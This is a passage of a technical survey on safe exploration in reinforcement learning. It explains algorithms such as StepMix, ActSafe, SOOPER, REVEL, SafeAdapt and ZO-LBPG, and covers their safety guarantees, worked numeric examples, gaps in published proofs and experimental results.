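Each episode on the baseline can lose up to H in reward, so the loss from using it is at most H times the sum of the λ's. By the rearranged formula, this is at most H/g times the sum of (1 − λ)(w − τ). Here the excess w − τ is weighted by 1 − λ, the probability that the learner runs the candidate and collects the data that will reduce the excess, so the counting argument above gives √K. The earlier proof dropped the factor 1 − λ and compensated with a worst-case bound on it, which added another H/g. With a margin of 0.1, the change from 1/g² to 1/g reduces that factor in the bound from 100 to 10.

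In terms of S and H, the new leading term is H³S√(AK)/g, the same as DOPE's, although S-OPS solves a harder problem in which the rewards change.

A baseline with a small margin still slows S-OPS throughout the run. MA-OPS (margin-adaptive optimistic policy search), which Zuo and Stradi use to match their lower bound, therefore first looks for a baseline with a larger margin. It picks the policy that could have the largest margin as a candidate and mixes it with the original baseline as S-OPS does. The search stops when the candidate's guaranteed margin is at least half of the largest margin that still seems possible, and MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with the candidate as the baseline. During the search, the learner updates its estimates only after an episode in which it ran the candidate, so the epochs have random lengths and can be longer when the original baseline's margin is smaller.

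### StepMix and EpsMix: protecting the baseline's reward

In conservative exploration, the limit applies to reward instead of cost. A company that already has a decent policy may want a learner to improve on it without ever doing much worse. Earlier algorithms usually applied this rule to the total reward so far, so a learner that had collected enough reward with the baseline could do much worse in later episodes while it experimented. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires an expected reward of at least γ in every episode. Let κ be the amount by which the baseline's expected reward exceeds γ.

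StepMix finds an optimistic policy and builds H + 1 candidates from it. Each candidate follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that. StepMix calculates a lower bound on each candidate's reward, takes the smallest h whose bound is at least γ, and mixes that candidate with the one for h − 1. Suppose γ is 2.2 and the lower bounds are 2.3 for h = 2 and 2.0 for h = 1. These two candidates differ only in the second step. There, StepMix takes the optimistic action with probability (2.3 − 2.2)/(2.3 − 2.0), or one third, which lowers the bound to exactly 2.2. EpsMix instead chooses between the baseline and the optimistic policy once per episode, as S-OPS does.

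Both algorithms have regret of order √(H³SAK), the best possible rate even without a safety rule, plus a term that doesn't grow with K apart from logarithms. The margin κ affects only this extra term, whereas in DOPE the factor 1/g multiplies √K. This is because the best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so it exceeds γ by at least κ. After a limited number of episodes, the learner can therefore certify the optimistic policy and stop mixing. Under a cost limit, the best policy often has no such margin, as in the harder case for Safe-LUCB.

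Li and colleagues also compared the algorithms on a random problem with four states, two actions and three steps. For DOPE and OptPess-LP, they rewrote the reward rule as a cost limit. In ten runs, DOPE was the first to stop using the baseline policy but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never stopped using it. The test suits StepMix and EpsMix because they exploit the link between reward and safety, while DOPE treats the two as unrelated.

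### Starting without a known-safe policy

When nobody can name a safe policy but there are records of past operation, StepMix can learn its baseline from those records if the policy that produced them was safe. The number of recorded episodes it needs is of order H⁵SA divided by the square of that policy's margin. In this case, whoever operated the system before took the risk of the first trials.

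Without records, the learner has to accept some violations. Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for a learner that knows only that a policy with cost c₀ exists. The algorithm estimates costs optimistically but tightens the limit by a buffer that shrinks roughly as 1/√k in episode k. The total violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on K. However, this total is net, so an episode with cost below the limit can cancel one with cost above it.

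*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with several rewards at once. It uses the same mixing rule as S-OPS and counts only cost above the limit as a violation. If the learner knows a safe policy but not its cost, it first runs that policy until the observed margin is clearly larger than the statistical error. These episodes don't violate the constraint. With H = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million episodes in total, this phase takes at most about 900 episodes if the margin is 4, and about 58,000 if it is 0.5.

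If the learner knows no safe policy at all, it begins with an estimation phase that uses two opposing procedures. One puts more weight on whichever limits the learner is breaking, and the other looks for policies that reduce the weighted cost. The learner adds up the observed slack under each limit, counting violations as negative slack. The phase ends when every total exceeds a threshold that grows roughly like √t, where t is the number of episodes so far. Since a policy with some margin exists, the totals eventually grow in proportion to t and exceed the threshold. The learner's baseline is then to pick one of its t past policies at random and run it for an episode. Some of those policies may be unsafe, but their average cost is within every limit.

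With high probability, the total excess is at most H times the length of the estimation phase, and every later policy is safe. With a single limit, the length is of order H⁴S²A/ρ², where ρ is the largest margin that any policy attains. In DOPE's streaming problem ρ is 5, because a policy that never uses the fast service has no cost. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the phase could last about 350,000 episodes in the worst case, with a total excess of up to 3.5 million. It would probably end much sooner in a real run. An engineer could remove the phase entirely by specifying in advance that the slow service has no cost.

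## ActSafe and SOOPER: safe policy sets with learned dynamics models

OptPess-LP, DOPE and S-OPS count how often each action in each state leads to each next state. A car or a robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same state, so most of these counts would stay at zero. SafeOpt can handle continuous quantities, but only for policies with a few parameters. ActSafe and SOOPER learn a model that predicts the next state and use it to estimate the cost of any policy, including a neural network. In practice, neither algorithm has to list the policies in its known-safe set.

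### A model with limits on its error

Both algorithms assume that the next state equals f(s,a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is fixed but unknown. After n episodes, the learner has a prediction μ_n(s,a) and an uncertainty σ_n(s,a) for every state and action. A model is plausible if it never differs from μ_n by more than β_n·σ_n. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its highest expected cost across all plausible models.

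This cost is a valid upper bound if the learner's model is calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f stays among the plausible models after every episode. A Gaussian process is calibrated under the assumption used for SafeOpt, that f has a norm of at most B under a known kernel. As with SafeOpt, B is hard to find in practice for both algorithms.

### ActSafe: learning the dynamics before earning reward

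In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an episode has T steps and its expected total cost must not exceed d. The learner knows the reward and cost functions and has to learn only the dynamics. It starts with an initial set of safe policies, for example from a simulator or demonstrations. The dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz continuous with constants L_f and L_c.

After each episode, the learner adds a policy π to its known-safe set if the set already contains some π′ with

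P_n(π′) + D(π,π′) ≤ d.

Here P_n(π′) is the pessimistic cost of π′, and D limits how much more π can cost. D is the expected sum, over the steps of an episode under π′, of

L_c·‖π(s) − π′(s)‖ + T·C_max·L_f·‖π(s) − π′(s)‖/σ,

where C_max is the highest cost of a step and σ is the noise level. (Each term also has a cap.) The first term covers the cost of the different action itself. The second covers the chance that this action leads somewhere worse, which could affect the cost of the whole remaining episode. The noise helps here, because it makes the next states of two similar actions hard to tell apart.

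Safety follows by induction. The seed is safe by assumption, and the true cost of each new policy is at most the true cost of its neighbour plus D, and that sum is at most d.

Like StageOpt, ActSafe first expands the set and then optimises. For the first n* episodes, the learner ignores the reward and picks the policy in the set and the plausible model that together give the highest total uncertainty σ_{n−1} along the predicted path. The data from these episodes narrow the range of plausible models, which lowers the pessimistic costs and lets more policies into the set. The learner then optimises the reward.

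### How long the theorem says expansion takes

The theorem of As and colleagues has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs is safe. After n* episodes, the policy with the best guaranteed reward is also within ε of the best policy in the reachable set, which contains everything that H rounds of expansion could add if the learner knew all costs to within ε. The required n* is the smallest number that satisfies

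n*/(γ·β⁴) ≥ (H + 1)·T⁶·C⁴·K/ε².

Here γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics, C grows with the number of state dimensions and the size of costs and rewards, and K depends on the kernel and the noise.

These numbers are far too large to be practical. Suppose each episode has ten steps, the state has two dimensions, the noise level is 0.1, and the Lipschitz constants, the highest cost and reward per step, and the model's initial uncertainty are all 1. Changing every action by 0.001 then gives D = 1.01, a tenth of the highest possible total cost. With a spare margin of 1 at every stage, the learner needs about 500 rounds of expansion to reach a policy whose actions differ from the seed's by 0.5. For ε = 1, the formula gives about 7 billion episodes, even with β and γ set to 1. The proof also divides C by the noise level, but the theorem omits this division. Including it would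 multiply the number of episodes by 10,000.

The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing that the method is sound and that expanding the safe policy set requires data from places where the model is uncertain. In the Gaussian process experiments, this expansion took ten episodes.

### Where the practical version departs from the theory

The distance D is hard to evaluate in continuous spaces, so the practical version drops it. It accepts any policy whose own pessimistic cost is at most d and enforces this limit during the policy search. The known-safe set is then implicit, meaning the learner can test whether a policy belongs to it without computing the whole set.

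The new set need not lie inside the theoretical one, although As and colleagues say it does. A policy far from every policy in the seed may still have a low pessimistic cost. If the model is calibrated, such a policy is safe, because its true cost cannot exceed its pessimistic cost. The change may even help, because the learner no longer has to move through the space of policies in tiny steps. However, the seed itself may fail the test at the start, as in C-UCRL's first epochs.

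The changes go further for tasks with camera images, where the learner trains several neural networks and treats their disagreement as its uncertainty. This finite set of models is not guaranteed to include the true dynamics. Newly initialised networks also cannot predict danger, so the learner first collects 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. These steps, less than 5% of the data, stand in for data collected in a supervised setting such as a test track, but on a real robot someone would have to make that setting safe.

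After the expansion stage, the practical version continues to update its model while maximising an optimistic estimate of the reward subject to the pessimistic cost limit, so new policies can still enter the set.

### What ActSafe achieved in simulation

The Gaussian process version of ActSafe learned two standard control tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and then had to plan how to swing each one up. As and colleagues compared it with OPAX, which seeks information without regard to safety, and with a version of ActSafe that relied on its mean prediction. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning, while both alternatives were unsafe. It earned less reward than they did because it was pessimistic about safety.

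The image version of ActSafe controlled a simulated robot in Safety Gym, a collection of navigation tasks with hazards. It was compared with LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO over ten random seeds. ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the others on all tasks and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. BSRP-Lag generally did worse than ActSafe and LAMBDA on both safety and reward. The comparison is fair because all the algorithms had the same warm-up period, but it doesn't test learning safely from the first step.

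Three further navigation tasks gave no reward for just getting closer to the goal. A version that pursued only the reward did much worse than ActSafe. ActSafe violated the constraint once across the three tasks. In a similar test with the pole and cart, only ActSafe and a learner with a reward bonus for uncertainty found useful policies, and ActSafe's was better. Random exploration failed there even though it was allowed to be unsafe. These results support deliberate exploration, but they don't show that it needs a separate stage.

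### SOOPER: a safe policy that can take over at any moment

SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, starts from one cautious policy, called the prior. The prior has the same role as the baseline in earlier algorithms, but the learner can switch to it in the middle of an episode. It must therefore be cautious from every state where it might take over, not just from the usual starting states. Engineers can train such a policy in a simulator or on recorded data.

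Before each action, the learner adds two numbers:

- the cost it has incurred so far in this episode;
- the pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action now and following the prior from then on.

If the sum is below the limit d, the learner takes the action. Otherwise it follows the prior. With a limit of 5, a learner that has incurred a cost of 2 may take an action with a pessimistic cost of 2.4. After incurring 3, it may not take one with a pessimistic cost of 2.3. (Later costs count for less in SOOPER because of discounting, which these figures leave out.)

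Finding the worst plausible model is intractable, so SOOPER uses the learned model's mean prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of every step. In the theorem, this penalty is 5,940 times the model's uncertainty when the discount factor is 0.99, the state has four dimensions, the noise level is 0.1, β = 2 and costs are at most 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 everywhere would then add about 594 to the estimated discounted cost, although no policy can have a true discounted cost above 100. The learner would hardly ever leave the prior policy until its model was accurate to about a millionth. As with DOPE+, shrinking the penalty to a usable size gives up the formal guarantee.

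### A gap in the fallback rule

Wendl and colleagues state that the fallback rule keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. In a deterministic environment, this works because the learner makes sure before every action that it can still finish within the limit by switching to the prior.

The rule seems to need a further condition when chance plays a part. Suppose the limit is 5 and an episode begins with a random event. Half the time, the prior can then finish at no cost, and half the time a cost of 9 is unavoidable. The prior's expected cost is 4.5, so it is safe. After the lucky event, the learner has incurred no cost and may choose an action that costs 4.9. After the unlucky event, it falls back on the prior and incurs 9. The learner's expected cost is therefore 6.95, which exceeds the limit.

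In the lucky case, the learner has used up a margin that it needed for the unlucky one. One remedy would be for the learner to track how much each action adds to the prior's expected cost and stop once the total reaches the prior's safety margin. That margin is 0.5 in the example, so the learner could not take the action that costs 4.9. The flaw matters little if chance has only a small effect on cost, as in a nearly deterministic simulator.

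### Treating the fallback as the end of the episode

SOOPER trains its new policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback rule would switch to the prior. The learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from that state onward. This training problem has no separate cost constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

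Suppose a car can reach its goal by three routes. The prior's slow route earns 4. A middle route earns 6 and never triggers the fallback. A fast route would earn 10, but under the current model the fallback stops the car after it has earned 2, and the prior would earn only 1 more from there. The learner therefore values the fast route at 3 and prefers the middle one.

If the learner looked only at this value, it would never discover that the fast route is safe. SOOPER therefore adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward at each step. If the bonuses on the fast route add up to 4, its value rises to 7 and the learner tries it. The prior takes over partway, but the learner keeps the data from the first part. This data makes the model more accurate, so the prior takes over later on the next attempt. Once the learner can drive the whole route without triggering the prior, the route is worth the full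 10.

In this way, the known-safe set grows while the learner works on its task. The learner can run some policies from start to finish and the opening part of many others. S-OPS cannot run only part of a policy because it picks one policy for the whole episode.

SOOPER updates its model, cost estimates and policy after each episode, but checks safety before every action.

### Why SOOPER has a bound on cumulative regret

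ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy at the end. During the expansion stage, the learner may earn almost nothing. Wendl and colleagues instead bound the total reward lost over N episodes by order

Γ^(7/2)·√N,

where Γ is the most that a number of samples of order N·log N can reveal about the dynamics. Tabular algorithms such as DOPE already had bounds on cumulative regret, so the advance is in extending them to continuous states and actions.

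The proof splits the loss into two parts. The first arises because the learner's policy is not yet the best one for the simulated problem. That problem has no cost constraint, so existing regret analysis applies. The second arises because the fallback would interrupt even the best safe policy, though less often as the model improves. The uncertainty bonus is large enough to cover both parts, so whenever the learner could be losing much reward, it also collects informative data.

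The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). This holds for very smooth dynamics, where Γ grows roughly like a power of log N, but may fail for rougher ones. The analysis also assumes that the best policy's cost is below the limit by some margin, however small.

An algorithm with a separate expansion stage can still have a bound on cumulative regret. If Γ and β are ignored, ActSafe's error after n episodes of expansion is of order 1/√n, which gives the same trade-off as in Safe-LUCB. With the best choice of n, its total loss against the best policy in the reachable set is of order N^(2/3). SOOPER's combined objective improves on this when Γ grows slowly, and the learner doesn't have to decide when to switch from expansion to exploitation. SOOPER is not quite an anytime algorithm, because the penalty in the theorem depends on N.

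### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks from three benchmarks. They trained each prior under altered dynamics and then continued learning under the true dynamics. They compared SOOPER with three algorithms that started from the same priors. These were SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and CRPO and Primal-Dual, two common methods for constrained problems, neither of which guarantees safety during learning.

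The team averaged costs over batches of 128 runs and recorded the highest average during training. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and on each it earned about as much reward as any other algorithm that did so, or more. It also stayed within the limit in two further tests. In one, it controlled a pole and cart from small greyscale images. In the other, it started from a prior trained on two million recorded transitions and outperformed all the other algorithms.

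The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller sent 60 commands per second, and the motors and tracking cameras added delays. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and satisfied the safety constraint throughout training.

The main comparison leaves out ActSafe, so it cannot show how much SOOPER gains by expanding the set while it pursues reward.

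### Exploring in a finite time without resets

ActSafe and SOOPER reset the system between episodes, but a drone in flight cannot return to its starting point whenever an episode ends. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that works without resets. It uses the stricter meaning of safety, under which every state along the path must be allowed. The framework requires a small known region where the system can stay safely forever, and every plan must lead back there under all plausible models and all noise up to a known bound.

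Among these plans, the learner looks for one that would reach a very uncertain state under at least one plausible model, and carries it out. If the real system follows the predicted path, the learner gets a useful measurement at the uncertain state. If the system departs from the path by more than the noise can explain, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the data from that point are useful too.

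Each plan yields at least a minimum amount of information, and the total available grows slowly, so exploration must end after a limited number of plans. By then, the learner has certified essentially every policy that respects the limits with a margin ε and can be reached from its first policies without crossing unsafe ones. SafeOpt has the same reachability restriction.

The margin ε cannot be smaller than a multiple of the noise bound, and this multiple can be very large because small errors may grow at every step of a plan. If errors grow by 50% per step over 20 steps, and the uncertainty has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, then the uncertainty the learner must look for is over 3,000 times the noise bound. The guarantee is much more useful for systems that dampen errors.

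Exploring every safe policy is also wasteful if only a few matter for the task. SageDynX, the practical algorithm in the same work, stops exploring when the reward it can already guarantee is close to the highest reward that any plausible model allows. It also replans as soon as it has a useful measurement, so it keeps a safe way back but doesn't have to use it.

Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with a two-stage method similar to ActSafe, but without resets. In simulation, a drone had to follow a heart-shaped path and a car had to follow a track. The two-stage method explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before turning to the task. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of the two-stage method's cumulative regret in both cases. This is more direct evidence against a separate expansion stage than the ActSafe or SOOPER experiments provide. A shorter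 first stage might have narrowed the gap, though.

### When the safe set can grow no further

A larger safe set lets the learner collect data in more places, and a better model lets it certify a larger set. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) defines the goal of safe exploration as the point where neither can improve the other. The paper considers deterministic environments in which every state must satisfy the constraint. Its feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs rather than policies. Under every plausible outcome, each pair must lead to an allowed state that also has an action in the zone.

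The algorithm, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), repeats two steps.

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It observes the outcome of every pair in that zone, then uses a Lipschitz constant L to rule out outcomes for pairs outside it.

For example, suppose braking at speed 3 leads to speed 2, and L is 1. Braking at speed 4 must then lead to a speed between 1 and 3, so the learner can rule out speeds of 4 and above without testing the brakes at speed 4. Yang and colleagues prove that without some assumption of this kind, data from inside the zone could never enlarge it. They also prove that the zone never shrinks, and that the process reaches the equilibrium if there are finitely many states and actions. Each round works like an epoch, since the zone stays fixed while the learner gathers all the data available inside it.

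Finding every outcome that can be ruled out is computationally hard, so the practical version uses a simpler test that misses some of them. It works only for discrete states and actions. The experiments measured the share of the true largest feasible zone that SEE found:

| Task | L | Rounds | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (position and speed) | 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
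| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3.00 | 10 | 95.78% |

SEE never violated a constraint, but on the pendulum it missed nearly half of the zone. The missing part may be impossible to certify from safe data, or the simpler test may have ruled out too few outcomes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

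The first three rows show how sensitive expansion is to prior knowledge. The true Lipschitz constant of the double integrator is 1.73. An estimate 10% too high only slowed SEE down, while one 16% too high stopped it almost at once. It mattered as much that the learner in these runs started out knowing the exact dynamics in a small area around the resting point. Without this knowledge, it found just 0.04% of the zone.

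Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it until the zone reaches a reasonable size, without going below the true value. This is risky when nobody knows the true value. Data from inside the zone can show that an estimate is too low there, but they can't rule out that the dynamics change faster outside it, where the learner will go next.

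## REVEL, SafeAdapt and ZO-LBPG: certifying each policy update

ActSafe and SOOPER can run neural networks as policies, but their safety depends on confidence bounds for a learned model. Some engineers want a proof that a policy can never reach an unsafe state, but proving this for a neural network can take hours or fail. Others have only human judgements of a policy's behaviour, which apply to the current policy and policies close to it. In both cases, the learner can obtain a certificate between rounds of training and then train only within the limits the certificate sets.

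### REVEL: a neural network behind a verified shield

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) report that the best tools of the time could not verify even one of the networks from their tasks within half an hour. Their algorithm, REVEL, therefore verifies a much simpler policy instead of the network. This policy, called the shield, takes over when the network proposes an action that might be unsafe.

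Engineers first supply a worst-case model. For each state and action, it gives a set that contains every state that could come next. They also supply a first shield g and an invariant φ, which is a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every starting state.
- Under g, no transition in the worst-case model leads out of it.
- It contains no unsafe state.

In state s, the learner takes the network's action f(s) if every possible next state lies in φ. Otherwise it takes g(s). The next state is in φ either way, so g combined with any network is safe. The known-safe set contains all these combinations, so training the network cannot take the learner outside the set.

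The shield still determines how much freedom the network has. If a car approaches a wall at 10 metres per second, a shield that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop it, so the shield must take over about that far from the wall. A shield that brakes twice as hard needs 12.5 metres, so the network stays in control for longer.

Earlier methods built the shield before learning and never changed it. REVEL updates it by repeating three steps.

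1. **Lift.** The learner trains a network to imitate the current shield and places it behind that shield.
2. **Update.** It improves the network by gradient steps while the shield and the invariant stay fixed.
3. **Project.** It looks for a new shield that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible, and proves an invariant for it.

The shields are piecewise linear, with a separate linear rule for each region of the state space. During projection, the learner splits a region in two, fits a safe rule to each half, and keeps the split if the new shield imitates the improved policy better. It fits each rule by gradient steps. Before each step, a verifier certifies a box of parameters around the current rule, and the learner stays inside that box. The verifier therefore has to check only the rules in these boxes, not the whole set of safe rules.

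The projection optimizes for a similar policy rather than a large invariant, so a new shield could restrict the network more in some states. The known-safe set may therefore shrink, unlike SafeOpt's, which never shrinks.

### What projection and approximate gradients add to the regret

In REVEL's theorem, J(g) is the expected cost of a shield, g* is the best shield in the class, and T is the number of rounds. The average excess cost satisfies

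E[(1/T)·Σ J(g_t)] − J(g*) = O(σ·√(1/T + ε) + β + L·ζ),

where σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates. If the projections and gradients were exact, the average would fall as 1/√T, and total regret would grow as √T. Three kinds of error prevent this:

- **Projection.** ε bounds the distance between the shield that the learner finds and the closest safe one.
- **Sampling.** β bounds the bias that comes from estimating the gradient from samples.
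- **Approximate gradient.** REVEL uses the gradient for the network in place of the gradient for the combined policy. ζ bounds the probability that the shield acts, and L limits how fast the gradient of J can change. When the shield acts, the action doesn't depend on the network, so the learner gets no information about how to improve the network.

None of these errors shrinks as T grows, so total regret can grow in proportion to T. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the first term is 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1.

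The published proof of the last term bounds the gradient error by a constant plus a multiple of ζ, then mistakenly drops the constant. A more direct argument avoids the problem. The two gradients differ only when the shield acts, which has probability at most ζ, and the theorem's assumptions limit how much each such case can contribute. The error is therefore at most a multiple of ζ, though not the same multiple as in the published proof.

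The theorem also assumes that J is convex in the policy, which is generally false in reinforcement learning. It bounds the cost of the shields, but the learner mostly runs the combined policies.

### What updating the shield gained and cost

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks and built a worst-case model for each by hand. The learner replaced its shield five times per run, at even intervals. The proofs covered only a fixed number of steps.

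The REVEL paper compares its method with DDPG, a standard algorithm with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, and CPO, which limits expected cost. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety rules on eight of the ten tasks. CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum task, and DDPG averaged 4,956 on a car-racing task. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG, or better, on seven tasks.

The REVEL experiments also include a version without shield updates, which directly tests whether updating the known-safe set helps. Updating improved performance on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In a cruise-control task, the car with updated shields closed the gap to the car ahead faster and braked later than the car with the fixed shield. On the other six tasks, updating brought no clear gain.

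On eight of the tasks, finding shields took 87% of the training time on average. In a noisy two-dimensional driving task, finding shields took 25,514 seconds, or about 85 minutes per shield, while training the network took 935 seconds. The run had at least 1,000 episodes, so finding a new shield before each episode would have taken about two months.

All of this relies on the worst-case model, which REVEL never corrects. REVEL uses its data to help choose which shield to certify, but not to prove that the shield is safe. If the model assumes dry roads and the road is icy, the proof does not guarantee safety.

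### SafeAdapt: a certified box of network parameters

REVEL certifies boxes of parameters for linear rules. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certifies a box of parameters for a small neural network. It considers a learner that has a safe policy for one task and must adapt it to another. Ordinary training on the new task can make the policy unsafe on the old one.

The designer provides a labelling function that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. A state is critical if at least one action there is unsafe. The network passes if its most probable action is safe in every critical state. To get a network that passes, Anisimov and colleagues train one on the old task and then tune it on the list of safe actions, which covers states that the policy might never visit.

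The learner then looks for as large a box as it can find around the network's parameters in which every network passes. The box can have a different half-width for each parameter. To check a box, the learner passes the parameter intervals through the network layer by layer to get bounds on the outputs.

Checking the most probable action directly is awkward for an optimiser because that action can change abruptly. SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has M safe actions, it requires

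total probability of the safe actions > M/(1 + M).

At least one safe action must then have a probability above 1/(1 + M), while the unsafe actions together have a probability below it. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 0.75. The test is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if one safe action has probability 0.25 and four unsafe actions have 0.1875 each, the safe action is the most probable, but the network fails the test. SafeAdapt also applies the highest threshold to every critical state, so a state with one safe action may have to meet 0.75 when 0.5 would be enough.

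Training on the new task can use any gradient method. After each step, the learner moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge. For example, if a parameter's allowed range is 0.75 to 0.85 and a step would raise it to 0.9, the learner sets it to 0.85. The learner needs no further verification during training.

### Safe on the old task only

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least one safe action in every critical state, an original network that passes the test, and a policy that always takes its most probable action. Under these conditions, every network in the box is safe on the old task, from any safe starting state and for any number of steps.

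SafeAdapt prevents a learner from forgetting safe behaviour, but its certificate doesn't cover the new task, so the learner may run into any hazard there while exploring. The learner also picks actions at random during training, so even the old task would be safe only if the learner always took the most probable action instead.

Anisimov and colleagues tested it in Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The holes moved between the two tasks. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with EWC, which penalises changes to important parameters but sets no hard limit. These are the averages over ten runs on a 4 × 4 grid:

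| Method | Safe runs on the old task | Reward on the old task | Reward on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The network's input included a label for the current task, which makes it easier to keep two behaviours separate. In a second game, which had no such label, the agent had to collect apples and avoid poisoned ones. All three methods produced safe runs on the old task, but only SafeAdapt chose safe actions in every critical state, including those the runs never reached. It earned as much reward on the new task as unrestricted training did.

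On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task was 0.88, while the other two methods always succeeded. This suggests that the box can exclude good policies. However, ten runs that each succeed or fail cannot average 0.88. Seven successes in eight runs would round to 0.88, so two runs may be missing.

### ZO-LBPG: a step that uses up at most half the margin

Neither REVEL nor SafeAdapt would help a language model avoid harmful answers, because nobody can list all the harmful answers or write a worst-case model of them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ZO-LBPG (zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient), an algorithm that relies on human judgements instead.

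Evaluators answer yes-or-no questions about whether one response is more helpful than another, whether it is more harmless, and whether a single response is harmless enough. A formula called a link function converts the share of "yes" answers into a difference in score. In the usual formula, 73% "yes" answers corresponds to a difference of 1.

To find out how to improve, the learner shifts its parameters slightly in many random directions and asks evaluators to compare responses from the shifted and unshifted policies. The shifted policies must also be safe, because people see their responses. A policy counts as safe if its expected harmlessness score stays above a limit, so individual responses can still be harmful.

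The learner maximises a barrier objective,

expected helpfulness + η·Σ log(margin_i),

where margin_i is the policy's safety margin on constraint i. In the gradient, each constraint has the weight η/margin_i. With η = 0.05, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5 and 5 at a margin of 0.01, so the learner turns away from a limit more strongly as it gets closer.

A large step could still jump over the limit. Let a be the lower confidence bound on a margin, b an upper bound on how fast the margin changes in the direction of the step, and M a bound on the curvature. The learner makes the step no longer than

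a / (√(M·a) + 2b)

for any constraint. A step of length u can reduce the margin by at most u·b + M·u²/2, which is then at most a/2. With a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and M = 0.5, the longest step is 0.152 and can use up at most 0.082 of the margin. A second cap on the step size ensures that the barrier objective does not fall.

### The safety theorem

Halving a margin ten times leaves less than a thousandth of it, so the rule for single steps doesn't keep the learner away from the limit in the long run. For this, the theorem needs several assumptions:

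- The learner starts from a policy with a known minimum margin on every constraint.
- The evaluators' answers follow known, smooth and strictly increasing link functions.
- The learner can generate two responses from the same random numbers, which makes comparisons less noisy.
- Small parameter changes have a bounded effect on the policy.
- Near the limits, some direction always increases all the small margins at once, at a rate of at least ℓ.

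If η is small enough, the shifts are small and the learner collects enough judgements, then with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates, every margin stays at or above cη. Every shifted policy keeps a margin of at least cη/2. The constant is

c = (3/2)·(ℓ/(18·m·L))^m,

where m is the number of constraints and L is the fastest rate at which an expected score can change.

This minimum margin can be extremely small. With three constraints, c is at most about 1/105,000, because ℓ cannot exceed L. The first experiment below used η = 0.05 and L = 0.5. With those values, the theorem would require more than 10³⁵ responses per update to estimate the margins accurately enough, but the experiment used at most 2,048.

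Chen and colleagues therefore based their confidence widths on the spread of the data and their curvature bound on measurements from the runs. They also set δ to 0.05 per update for 2,000 updates, which makes 1 − Tδ equal to −99, so the formal guarantee would be empty even with the full confidence widths. The experiments can show that the approach works in practice, but they don't test the theorem.

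### Experiments with simulated judges

The first experiment used a small decision process with six states, three actions and three constraints. Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, which adjusts a penalty for each constraint as it learns and aims to meet the constraints only on average. Both started from a safe policy that earned a reward of 3.87, while the best safe policy earned 5.31. The table gives results over ten runs.

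| Algorithm | Noise in the judgements | Unsafe policies | Smallest margin, including shifted policies | Final gap to the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| ZPGPD-HF | Low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| ZPGPD-HF | High | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The third column counts only the unshifted policies. ZO-LBPG gained about 60% of the possible improvement at low noise and 35% at high noise. Doubling the number of comparisons at low noise reduced the gap from 0.58 to 0.48, so uncertain gradients account for part of the loss.

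The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. The learner adjusted only eight numbers in a small add-on. Other models scored the responses, and the program simulated human answers from those scores. Over 300 updates, ZO-LBPG raised average helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74. ZPGPD-HF reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had estimated margins below zero.

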